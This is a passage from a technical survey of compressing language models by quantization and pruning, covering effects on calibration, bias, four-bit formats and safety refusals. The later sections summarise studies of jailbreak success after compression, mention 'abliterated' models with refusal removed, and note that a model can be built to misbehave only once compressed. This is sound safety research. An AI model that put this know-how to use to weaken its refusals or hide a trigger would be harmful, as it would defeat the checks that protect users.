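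Model A has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01. Model B has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.12. There are no flips between them, but a program that sends answers below 80% confidence to a person would catch 18 of model A's 20 mistakes and none of model B's. A low ECE does not guarantee that such a program would work. A model with the same accuracy that reported 80% confidence on all 100 questions would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not show which answers to check.

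*Sirius-Tiamat* shows how differently compression can affect a model's confidence and its decisions. The model is a text classifier with 421 million weights and 28 layers. It is much smaller than the language models discussed so far and cannot generate text. The table gives results on 1,494 items, without retraining. The original model's ECE was 5.8%.

| Build | Accuracy | Decisions changed | Change in ECE (points) |
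|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | – | – |
| 8-bit weights | 87.5% | 0.5% | +0.1 |
| 4-bit weights | 85.8% | 5.5% | −0.4 |
| Last 4 layers removed | 87.5% | 0.4% | +0.3 |
| Last 6 layers removed | 87.2% | 0.7% | +33.3 |
| Last 8 layers removed | 86.9% | 2.4% | +49.7 |

Rounding to 4 bits changed many more decisions than removing six layers, but it hardly affected calibration. With eight layers removed, the expected calibration error was 55.5%. The model was wrong on only 13% of items, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of that error, and underconfidence must account for the rest.

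*Temperature scaling* repaired most of this damage. It divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but keeps the order of the options, so no answer flips. With one fitted temperature, the ECE of the build without its last eight layers fell to 3.6%.

Retraining the same build for two rounds on correct labels raised its accuracy on the kinds of task it had trained on from 87.6% to 89.6%. Flips relative to the original model also rose, from 2.5% to 7.0%.

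Language models show a milder version of this split between decisions and confidence. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made 50 quantized versions of 10 models and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answer probabilities, scaled from 0 (all probability on one option) to 1 (probability spread evenly). Across most datasets, 10% to 20% of responses with uncertainty above 0.66 changed after quantization, compared with under 2% of those below 0.33. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its responses flipped, which suggests that uncertainty causes flips.

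After 4-bit rounding, the uncertainty of individual responses rose or fell by as much as 0.25 on some datasets, but the overall spread of uncertainty hardly changed. Quantization had mostly redistributed the uncertainty among responses. Calibration could still get worse, because confidence may have moved from right answers to wrong ones.

### Explanations after attention layers are removed

Tropeano and colleagues tested both calibration and explanations after pruning. They removed up to 16 attention sublayers, one at a time, from each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the sublayers that had the lowest block influence. They tested each version on eight datasets covering multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, sentiment and simple inference.

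The explanations are scores for how much each word of the input contributed to the answer. *LIME* runs the model on many copies of the input with random words missing, then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's confidence from which words are present. *Kernel SHAP* does much the same but weights the copies so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which are shares of credit assigned to contributors by a rule from game theory. An explanation is *faithful* if the words it ranks highest are the ones the model relied on.

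Tropeano and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in confidence when the highest-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with 90% confidence, and LIME ranks "dull" highest. If confidence is 50% without "dull" and 85% with "dull" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. The study averaged these drops over the top 10% to 50% of tokens, for 200 inputs per dataset.

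The pruned models often kept high accuracy while their calibration and faithfulness got worse. Both could also fluctuate considerably as each layer was removed, even while accuracy was stable. A developer who stops pruning when accuracy begins to fall may therefore already have a model with misleading confidence scores, or one for which LIME and SHAP no longer identify the important words.

The faithfulness results overlap with the confidence results, because both measures of faithfulness are differences in confidence. Suppose the pruned model still calls the review negative, but with 70% confidence, which drops to 50% when "dull" is removed. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.40 to 0.20, although the answer and the most important word are the same. Some of the measured loss of faithfulness could therefore come from changed confidence alone.

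Some of the accuracy figures are also more informative than others. With eight attention halves removed, Llama-2-7B fell only from 76.3% to 74.2% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On a film review dataset, removing one attention half raised accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0%. On another two-class sentiment dataset, the unpruned model scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, so stable accuracy there doesn't show that pruning preserved an ability.

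### Trust audits

Other researchers have tested many properties of the same compressed models at once, an approach established by two audits from 2024. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues) found that the effect of compression varied considerably across properties such as fairness, toxicity and robustness. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu and colleagues) measured harmful generated text separately from biased judgments about social groups, and found that pruning could reduce harmful text while increasing biased judgments. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* suggests that harmful text decreased because the models wrote worse overall, in which case the decrease is hardly a gain in safety.

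*UNICOMP*, a 2026 audit by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, covers newer models and adds distillation. It compares seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns give the share of the original model's score that each compressed model kept, and the last gives accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias. NVIDIA pruned the two Minitron models by half and then distilled them.

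| Build | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8% | 87.4% | 100% | 76.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2% | 87.6% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| SparseGPT, 50% zeros | 85.5% | 47.5% | 88.3% | 51.0% |
| Wanda, 50% zeros | 83.7% | 40.2% | 73.0% | 50.5% |
| Minitron, layers removed | 92.3% | 47.0% | 49.4% | 44.0% |
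| Minitron, width reduced | 95.1% | 61.4% | 44.7% | 43.2% |

Compression papers report knowledge tests most often, and these tests show the least damage. The GPTQ build's MMLU score stayed within 0.02 points of the original, but its score on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. The 4-bit builds beat the Wanda and SparseGPT builds in every column, although they need about half as much storage. SmoothQuant did much worse on BBQ than its knowledge score would suggest.

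The damage depends heavily on the model. Wanda lowered BBQ accuracy by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also kept 79% of its reasoning score. Von Rad and colleagues also tested models on 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, and concluded that a compressed model's performance does not indicate whether it has kept its safety, fairness or privacy. Calibrating the pruning on text suited to reasoning improved the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%, so some of the lost reasoning was avoidable.

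### Bias and the answer "unknown"

Some BBQ questions can't be answered from their text. A typical one mentions two people from different social groups and asks which of them did something. The correct choice is "unknown", and choosing the stereotyped group counts as bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* used 12,148 of these questions to test three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each version answered every question five times, with some randomness in the sampling. A question counted as newly biased if the original model never chose the stereotype in five tries and the quantized version chose it at least once.

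| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Random sampling alone could make some items newly biased, but the 8-bit results show that this effect is under 1%. The changes were also consistent, since the average scores imply that the 3-bit versions chose the stereotype in about 90% of tries on the items that changed. Perplexity was a poor predictor of new bias. At 4 bits, Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but the most newly biased items.

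*Quantization Undoes Alignment* interprets the result as a return to stereotypes learned before safety training. The totals fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that the 3-bit models lost some of their ability to withhold judgment and split the additional answers about equally between the two groups. Between 16 and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Answers naming the other group must therefore have risen by about the same amount, from about 6% to 13%.

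The net shift is smaller at more moderate compression. Hua and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit models on 13 bias datasets and found that only 11.4% of the changes in bias scores were statistically significant, with increases about as common as decreases. On BBQ and one other dataset, 13% to 14% of responses flipped even though the overall score did not change significantly. The flips did not cancel out for every group, and bias got worse by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

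In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) repeated the BBQ test with pruned models. They report that Wanda preserves perplexity while increasing bias, but at 50% pruning this was true of only one model in three.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, original | Wanda, 50% zeros | Wanda, 70% zeros | Rise in perplexity, 50% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
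| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

Mistral gave a stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time. Choosing at random among the three options would give one a third of the time, so the model has a real preference for the stereotype. Yet its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which would worry few developers. In Gemma and Phi, perplexity rose much more, but the share of stereotyped answers stayed almost the same. A developer who relied on perplexity to detect this bias would therefore have missed it in Mistral and wrongly suspected it in Gemma and Phi.

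At 70% pruning, Gemma chose "unknown" 33.7% of the time, the stereotype 33.2% and the other group 33.1%, which is what random guessing would produce. Rath and Maliakkal count 58.8% of its previously unbiased items as newly biased, but the model had probably lost the ability to answer the questions.

In BBQ, models only choose among fixed options. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested what models write when someone asks them to elaborate on a stereotype. Quantized models with four or more bits per weight rebutted the stereotype at least as often as the original models did. Those with 2.8 bits or fewer lost this behaviour, and some that could still write fluently supplied the stereotype instead.

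## Four-bit number formats and training for low precision, 2025 to 2026

Four bits per weight was still enough in the *QuantiBias* tests, and it also suits recent hardware. K-quants, GPTQ and AWQ normally store weights in about four bits, but the software multiplies them at a higher precision. NVIDIA's GPUs since the Blackwell generation can multiply four-bit numbers directly if the weights and activations are both in a four-bit floating-point format. *SEARCH YOUR BLOCK FLOATING POINT SCALES!* (Gupta, Prairie and colleagues, 2026) reports two to three times the throughput of 8-bit numbers, depending on the chip.

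### Eight magnitudes and a shared scale

A four-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, two exponent bits that form a number e from 0 to 3, and one fraction bit m. Its magnitude is

m / 2, if e = 0

2^(e−1) × (1 + m/2), otherwise

The four-bit floating-point format E2M1 can represent the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The steps are 0.5 wide near zero and 2 wide at the top, whereas integer codes are evenly spaced. Most weights are much smaller than the largest one nearby, so narrow steps near zero are useful.

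A block of neighbouring values shares one 8-bit scale, which stretches or shrinks the four-bit magnitudes to fit. The two main formats are MXFP4, a standard from the industry group Open Compute Project, and NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format. They differ in their blocks and scales.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | Power of two | 8-bit floating-point number |
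| Bits per value | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |

NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which takes almost no space.

Suppose a block's largest value is 7. The usual NVFP4 rule divides 7 by 6, the largest magnitude a four-bit value can represent, and rounds the result, 1.167, to the nearest available scale, 1.125. Dividing 7 by this scale gives 6.22, which rounds to 6, so the block stores 6 × 1.125 = 6.75. MXFP4 has no scale between 1 and 2. Its standard rule picks 1, which clips the 7 to 6. A scale of 2 avoids the clipping but doubles the gaps between representable values. The table adds two smaller values from the same block.

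| Value | MXFP4, scale 1 | MXFP4, scale 2 | NVFP4, scale 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.23 |

NVFP4 stores the 3 less accurately than MXFP4 does, but its total error is much smaller because it handles the largest value better.

*Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), a paper from Meta, measured the effect of each difference in two 8-billion-weight models. The finer scale improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 to 4 decibels, cutting the squared error by half or more. Halving the block size gained about 1 decibel, partly because fewer small activations rounded to zero (13% instead of 20%). But Meta estimates that the finer scale makes the multiplication circuits 12.6% larger, while the smaller blocks add only 2%.

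Meta's researchers therefore kept power-of-two scales but used blocks of 16 values, changed the rule for choosing scales, and added a more precise correction for every 128 values. This narrowed the average accuracy gap with NVFP4 from about 10% to under 1%. The resulting format is no longer standard MXFP4, so it doesn't help a model that already uses the standard blocks of 32. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compared the formats on different hardware and also found notable accuracy losses with MXFP4, but not with NVFP4, when weights and activations both had four bits.

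The result depends on how each block's scale is chosen as well as on the format. For each block in NVFP4, Gupta and colleagues tried several scales near the usual one and chose the scale with the least squared error. This reduced the rounding error by 27% and raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by up to 15 points.

### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization-aware training lets a model adapt to rounding. It repeats these steps:

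1. Round the weights, and usually the activations, to the target format.
2. Run training text through the rounded model and compute the loss.
3. Compute how the loss would change with each weight.
4. Use the result to update a high-precision copy of the weights, then round that copy again.

Step 3 is difficult because rounding is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so training can't use the slope to adjust the weights. The usual solution is the *straight-through estimator*, which rounds in the forward pass but ignores the rounding when computing slopes. *AllotNet* (2026), a small model of moral choices trained for NVFP4, uses it in this form.

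Suppose the high-precision copy of a weight is 2.4, which rounds to 2, and the loss would fall if the weight were larger. If each update adds 0.04, the first two don't change the rounded weight, so the model behaves as before. The third takes the copy to 2.52, which rounds to 3. Small updates can therefore add up until they change the rounded weight. If the program kept only the rounded weights, each of these updates would be lost to rounding.

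Quantization-aware training makes the finished model more efficient to run, but it doesn't make training more efficient, because the gradients stay in high precision. Other research tries to train entirely in four bits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) simulated this for a mixture-of-experts model on chips that lack four-bit multiplication, so it reports no speedup. Quantization-aware training also works with other formats, and *QATFactory* (2026) supports llama.cpp's Q4_K as well.

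### Copying the original model instead of its training data

Quantization-aware training normally uses the same kind of loss as the original training, which rewards the model for predicting the text it sees. *Quantization-aware distillation* uses the original model as the teacher instead, as in the retraining of pruned models. Training reduces the KL divergence between the original's next-token probabilities and the build's:

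KL = Σ p_original × ln(p_original / p_build)

Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 60% and another token 40%, while the build gives them 75% and 25%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for the original and −ln 0.75 = 0.29 for the build, so the build scores better, and training on this loss would push its 75% even higher. The KL divergence between the two is 0.05, and training to reduce it would move the build back towards 60%.

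Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared the two methods in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, training NVFP4 versions of Llama Nemotron Super, a model with 49 billion weights. On held-out text, ordinary quantization-aware training matched the original model's loss of 0.408, but the KL divergence from the original was 0.311. Distillation gave a slightly worse loss of 0.416, with a divergence of 0.004. The model from ordinary training was therefore as good as the original at predicting text, but its predictions were considerably different. Xin and colleagues compare this change to an extra stage of post-training.

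The difference also showed up in accuracy. The table gives scores on AIME 2025, the competition mathematics exam, in percent:

| Model | Original | NVFP4, no training | Quantization-aware training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron, 7B | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

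For the two smaller models, ordinary quantization-aware training gave worse results than quantizing them without further training. AceReason had learned much of its mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own successful answers. Xin and colleagues had only example solutions from an earlier stage to train on, and retraining the model to predict them undid some of its later progress. Distillation on the same solutions avoids this because the original model's probabilities reflect what it learned after that stage. On a vision-language model with a simpler training history, the two methods did about equally well.

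Distillation also needs little data, between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens for the five models tested. AceReason still scored 62.0% on AIME when distilled on programming examples alone. Distilling on random tokens barely helped, but it did not break the model. These results call for caution because Xin and colleagues tried ten saved versions from each training run and kept the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. This favours both training methods over plain rounding, so it can't easily explain distillation's lead over quantization-aware training.

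### Models released in four bits

Some developers now do this training themselves and publish the four-bit model as the main release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models post-trained with their expert weights in MXFP4. The experts hold more than 90% of the weights, so the larger model, with 117 billion weights, takes 60.8 GiB and fits on one 80 GB GPU. The smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory.

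Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion weights. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, quantization-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. The earlier Kimi K2.6 used 4-bit integers. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take about 5,200 GiB. The llama.cpp build described earlier started from 1,454 GiB, so the weights it rounded were already mostly in four bits.

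Outsiders may be unable to make the usual comparison with a 16-bit original for models like these, because the developer has published no 16-bit version. These models also avoid many of the errors that plain rounding would have caused, because they were trained with the rounding in place. Results from models rounded after training therefore don't directly apply to them.

### What four bits cost at different sizes

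Most open models are still released in 16 bits, with four-bit builds made afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models with closely related designs and training, so the accuracy lost in four-bit builds can be compared across sizes. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for the llama.cpp builds. The second column gives the number of pretraining tokens per weight, excluding weights that only convert between tokens and vectors.

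| Model | Tokens per weight | Original | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5,700 | 58.8% | 57.9% | 53.5% |
| 3.7B | 5,800 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 66.3% |
| 7B | 3,200 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| 32B | 680 | 84.7% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 610 | 85.3% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Quantizing to Q4_K_M lowered the scores of the two smallest models by 5.3 and 6.9 points but had no measurable effect on the two largest. These small models are meant for phones and laptops, where people most need compression.

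Kumar, Ankner and colleagues had predicted something like this in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They trained hundreds of small models, rounded them afterwards, and found that the rise in loss roughly followed

rise in loss ≈ C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because a and b were nearly equal, the damage depended mainly on tokens per weight. A plausible reason is that a model trained for longer stores more in each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more. Past some point, additional training data even made the rounded model worse.

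The K2-Horizon figures fit this quite well. The 3.7B model is four times the size of the 0.9B model but was trained on about as many tokens per weight, and both lost about 9% of their accuracy. If size alone mattered, the 0.9B model should have lost clearly more. But this is only one pair of models, and their post-training differed. Kumar and colleagues' own experiments went only up to 1.7 billion weights and 26 billion tokens.

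Size alone does not reliably predict how well a model tolerates NVFP4 rounding. Xin and colleagues report that plain rounding usually works for very large models and often hurts small ones, but in their AIME results the 49-billion-weight model lost 13.7 points and the 9-billion-weight model lost 1.3. The smaller model may have lost less partly because they kept several of its sensitive layers at 16 bits.

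K2-Horizon's NVFP4 builds lost 0.6 points at 375B parameters and 1.1 at 32B. The 375B build rounds only the experts, which hold 97% of the weights, and shrinks the model from 706 to 214 GiB. K2-Horizon's developers also kept the weights at four bits and varied the precision of the activations. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and 0.07 with 8-bit, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit. They conclude that rounding the activations causes the loss. They may be right, but each figure comes from a single run, and the 0.75-point gain from rounding only the weights is probably noise, so the 0.74-point loss could be noise too.

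Mixture-of-experts layers also make calibration harder. NVFP4 needs an advance estimate of the largest activation each matrix will receive. In the 375B model, each token is routed to only 8 of a layer's 192 experts, so calibration may miss a rarely used expert's largest inputs, which would then be clipped when the model is used. The developers therefore sent every calibration token through every expert. This makes some scales wider than necessary, but they considered that a smaller problem than clipping.

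### Choosing a recipe by divergence

When the losses are this small, benchmarks can't distinguish a good four-bit recipe from a slightly worse one. The company Reflection had this problem when it tried four NVFP4 recipes on Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights. The recipes' benchmark scores varied by up to 3.2 points, and none was clearly best (*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*, 2026).

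Reflection instead ran the original and each build on 64 transcripts of an AI agent at work, mostly writing software. Each transcript was 32,768 tokens long, and none had been used for calibration. Scaling by the largest value gave a KL divergence of 0.0315. Reflection chose a recipe that picks each block's scale to minimise the error in the layer's output, which gave 0.0290. Rounding the dense MLPs as well would have saved 0.5% of the space and raised the divergence to 0.0308, so Reflection kept them at 16 bits.

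Even the chosen build's most likely next token differed from the original's 3.2% of the time, or about 1,000 times per transcript. Most of these differences are evidently harmless. Over 22 benchmarks, the build scored 0.45 points lower on average. Reflection attributes the differences on individual benchmarks to random variation, but the build did worse on 16 and better on only 4. Chance would rarely produce such a split, so the build probably did lose a little capability. But it needed four GPUs instead of eight and produced up to six times as much text per GPU at the same speed for each user.

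### Small errors in long reasoning

Four-bit rounding harms long reasoning more than short answers. Plain rounding to NVFP4 lowered Llama Nemotron Super's score by 0.6 points on an instruction-following test, 4.4 on MATH-500 and 13.7 on AIME, where models may write many thousands of tokens per problem.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSET*, looked for the tokens at which rounding causes errors. Many were digits and operators, where the original model is almost certain. Rounding usually left the correct token as the most likely but slightly raised the probability of a wrong one. Because reasoning models pick tokens partly at random, they occasionally choose the wrong digit, and later steps build on it. Counting how often the most likely token changes would miss these errors.

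Even a tiny added risk of error matters when it is repeated thousands of times. If rounding adds a 0.01% chance of error at each of 5,000 digits and symbols, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or 39%, although a model may notice and correct some of the errors.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite problem at points where several continuations are reasonable. There, the rounded model concentrates on too few options. Instead of changing the weights, their method adjusts the sampling temperature. It lowers the temperature, making sampling less random, when the model is fairly sure of the next token compared with the rest of the current reasoning step, and raises it otherwise. This recovered up to 2.6 points on a set of AIME problems. The lower temperature has to be tuned for each model and task, and the gain is smaller than that from distillation for the most damaged model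 in NVIDIA's tests.

### Rounding the key-value cache

Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the key-value cache. For K2-Horizon's 7B model, a single text at the maximum length of 512K tokens needs 72 GiB of cache, compared with 17 GiB for the uncompressed weights. Its quantized builds shrink only the weights. Beam's NVFP4 build also keeps its cache at 16 bits by default, so readers can't tell from the name of a build's format how it stores the cache.

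Storing the cache in four bits can do much more damage than storing the weights that way. Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NVFP4-MLA*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. Both use *multi-head latent attention*, which caches one compressed vector per token for all heads to share, instead of separate keys and values. Ni and colleagues rounded both the cache and the attention computation to NVFP4:

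| Kimi K3 | 16 bits | Plain NVFP4 | Corrected NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 80.27 | 63.79 | 80.28 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.48 | 2.27 | 58.09 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 97.00 | 95.98 | 97.11 |

Testing the plain version only on RULER would have shown almost no damage, even though it had nearly lost its ability to write scientific code. DeepSeek-R1's average fell less, from 59.80 to 54.09, and the correction also restored it fully.

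The correction works because most of the harmful error is in the last 64 of the 576 cached channels, which contain unusually large values. For those channels, the cache also stores a second four-bit number that records the first one's rounding error. In the earlier example, where 7 was stored as 6.75, the second number would represent the missing 0.25. Each DeepSeek-R1 token then needs (576 + 64) × 4.5 / 8 = 360 bytes per layer instead of 1,152, a 3.2-fold reduction.

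Gupta and colleagues protect tokens rather than channels, keeping the first few and the most recent in high precision and rounding the rest. They also search for better scales. Their method lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.1-70B with four-bit attention from 3.40 to 2.63.

### Which build the safety results describe

A developer may publish a 16-bit model, several compressed builds and one set of safety results. Only some model documentation identifies which build the results are for.

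Beam's report is the most explicit. Reflection ran its own safety tests on all three releases and gives separate results:

| Beam build | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These figures are net shifts, and the report doesn't say how many individual requests changed from refusal to compliance or back.

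*gpt oss*, a copy of the documentation for OpenAI's models, states that all evaluations used the same MXFP4 quantization as the released weights. OpenAI applied this quantization during post-training, when it also taught the models to refuse, so the refusals developed together with the four-bit weights.

K2-Horizon comes with 23 quantized builds and a safety evaluation of more than 16,000 scored answers per model. The safety results list each model's size but not its format. This omission matters most for the 0.9B and 3.7B models, which lost the most accuracy in Q4_K_M. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the quantization format but gives the properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed".

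## Whether rounding changes what a model refuses, 2025 to 2026

When a developer publishes safety results for only one build, users of other builds have to guess whether theirs refuse the same requests. Researchers disagree about whether quantization makes models less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it tested did. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that most 4-bit models were as safe as their originals or safer. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether these findings might differ because each build has its own rounding errors. These studies concern accidental changes, but a developer can also deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after someone compresses it.

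### Less refusal, more refusal or no change

Many of these studies report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some requests are plain, and others are *jailbreaks*, worded to get around a model's refusals.

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models at 16 bits, as 8-bit GPTQ builds and as 4-bit AWQ builds, at six sampling temperatures. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature changed average rates only modestly but had more effect on individual requests, with the share of unstable decisions reaching 53.0% at the highest temperature. Combining quantization with a high temperature usually did no more damage than the sum of their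 separate effects.

The effect may also depend on how heavily the model is compressed. *Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that pruning 10% to 30% of a model or quantizing it to as few as 4 bits made it more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made it less resistant. The type of attack may matter too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites a study in which quantized models became harder to attack with jailbreaks transferred from other models but easier to attack directly.

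Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the best quantization method depends on the model. They used 1,067 English prompts that a well-behaved model would often decline. Another model labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels 92% of the time. QUIK leaves the most important channels unrounded, while QuIP# and AQLM store one code for several weights. The table gives the share of safe replies.

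| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

Among the 4-bit builds, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Kaya reports that a later version of the study, which covers 66 builds, still finds that no method is consistently the safest.

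### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers

Some of the apparent loss of safety comes from broken text. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists label replies from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of safe replies fell from 90.6% for the original model to 78.8% for the 2-bit QuIP# version. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, while gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3% and accounted for about half of the fall in safe replies.

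An automatic classifier can mistake broken text for a successful attack. Al Hakim and colleagues found that an 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet it scored a 100% attack success rate on two standard safety tests. They left this build out of their analysis.

Multiple-choice safety tests can miss a loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues included an *abliterated* copy of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning one with its refusal direction removed. Only 63.3% of the copy's replies were safe, compared with 93.1% of the original's, but both models scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The copy could still recognise the safe option, so a stable SafetyBench score is weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

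### Larger losses in Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested harmful requests in three languages. The table gives the share of replies that they classed as safe.

| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
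| | AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

Only the Llama builds clearly lost safety in English, but every 4-bit build did in Korean and Arabic. An audit in English alone would have missed most of the change. Some of the loss may be a loss of language ability, because replies that are nonsense or unrelated to the request don't count as safe, and a model is more likely to produce them in a language it handles badly.

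The study concludes that dynamic quantization, which computes the scales for the activations while the model runs, is more stable than static quantization, which fixes everything in advance. The number of bits probably explains more of the difference than whether the method is dynamic or static. Both dynamic methods use 8 bits, while the less stable static methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use 4. SmoothQuant is static but uses 8 bits, and it was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

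### Good text quality with lost refusals

Developers often test a build's text quality first and its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar tested whether a good quality score can replace a safety test. The audit covers 51 versions of six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. Six are baselines, normally at 16 bits. The other 45 comprise 34 llama.cpp builds from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds.

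Kadadekar calls a build a *hidden danger* if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Quality is measured with BERTScore, which uses another model's vectors to score how close a text is to a reference answer. Nine builds met the definition, and a tenth, the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B, narrowly missed the quality limit.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
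|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
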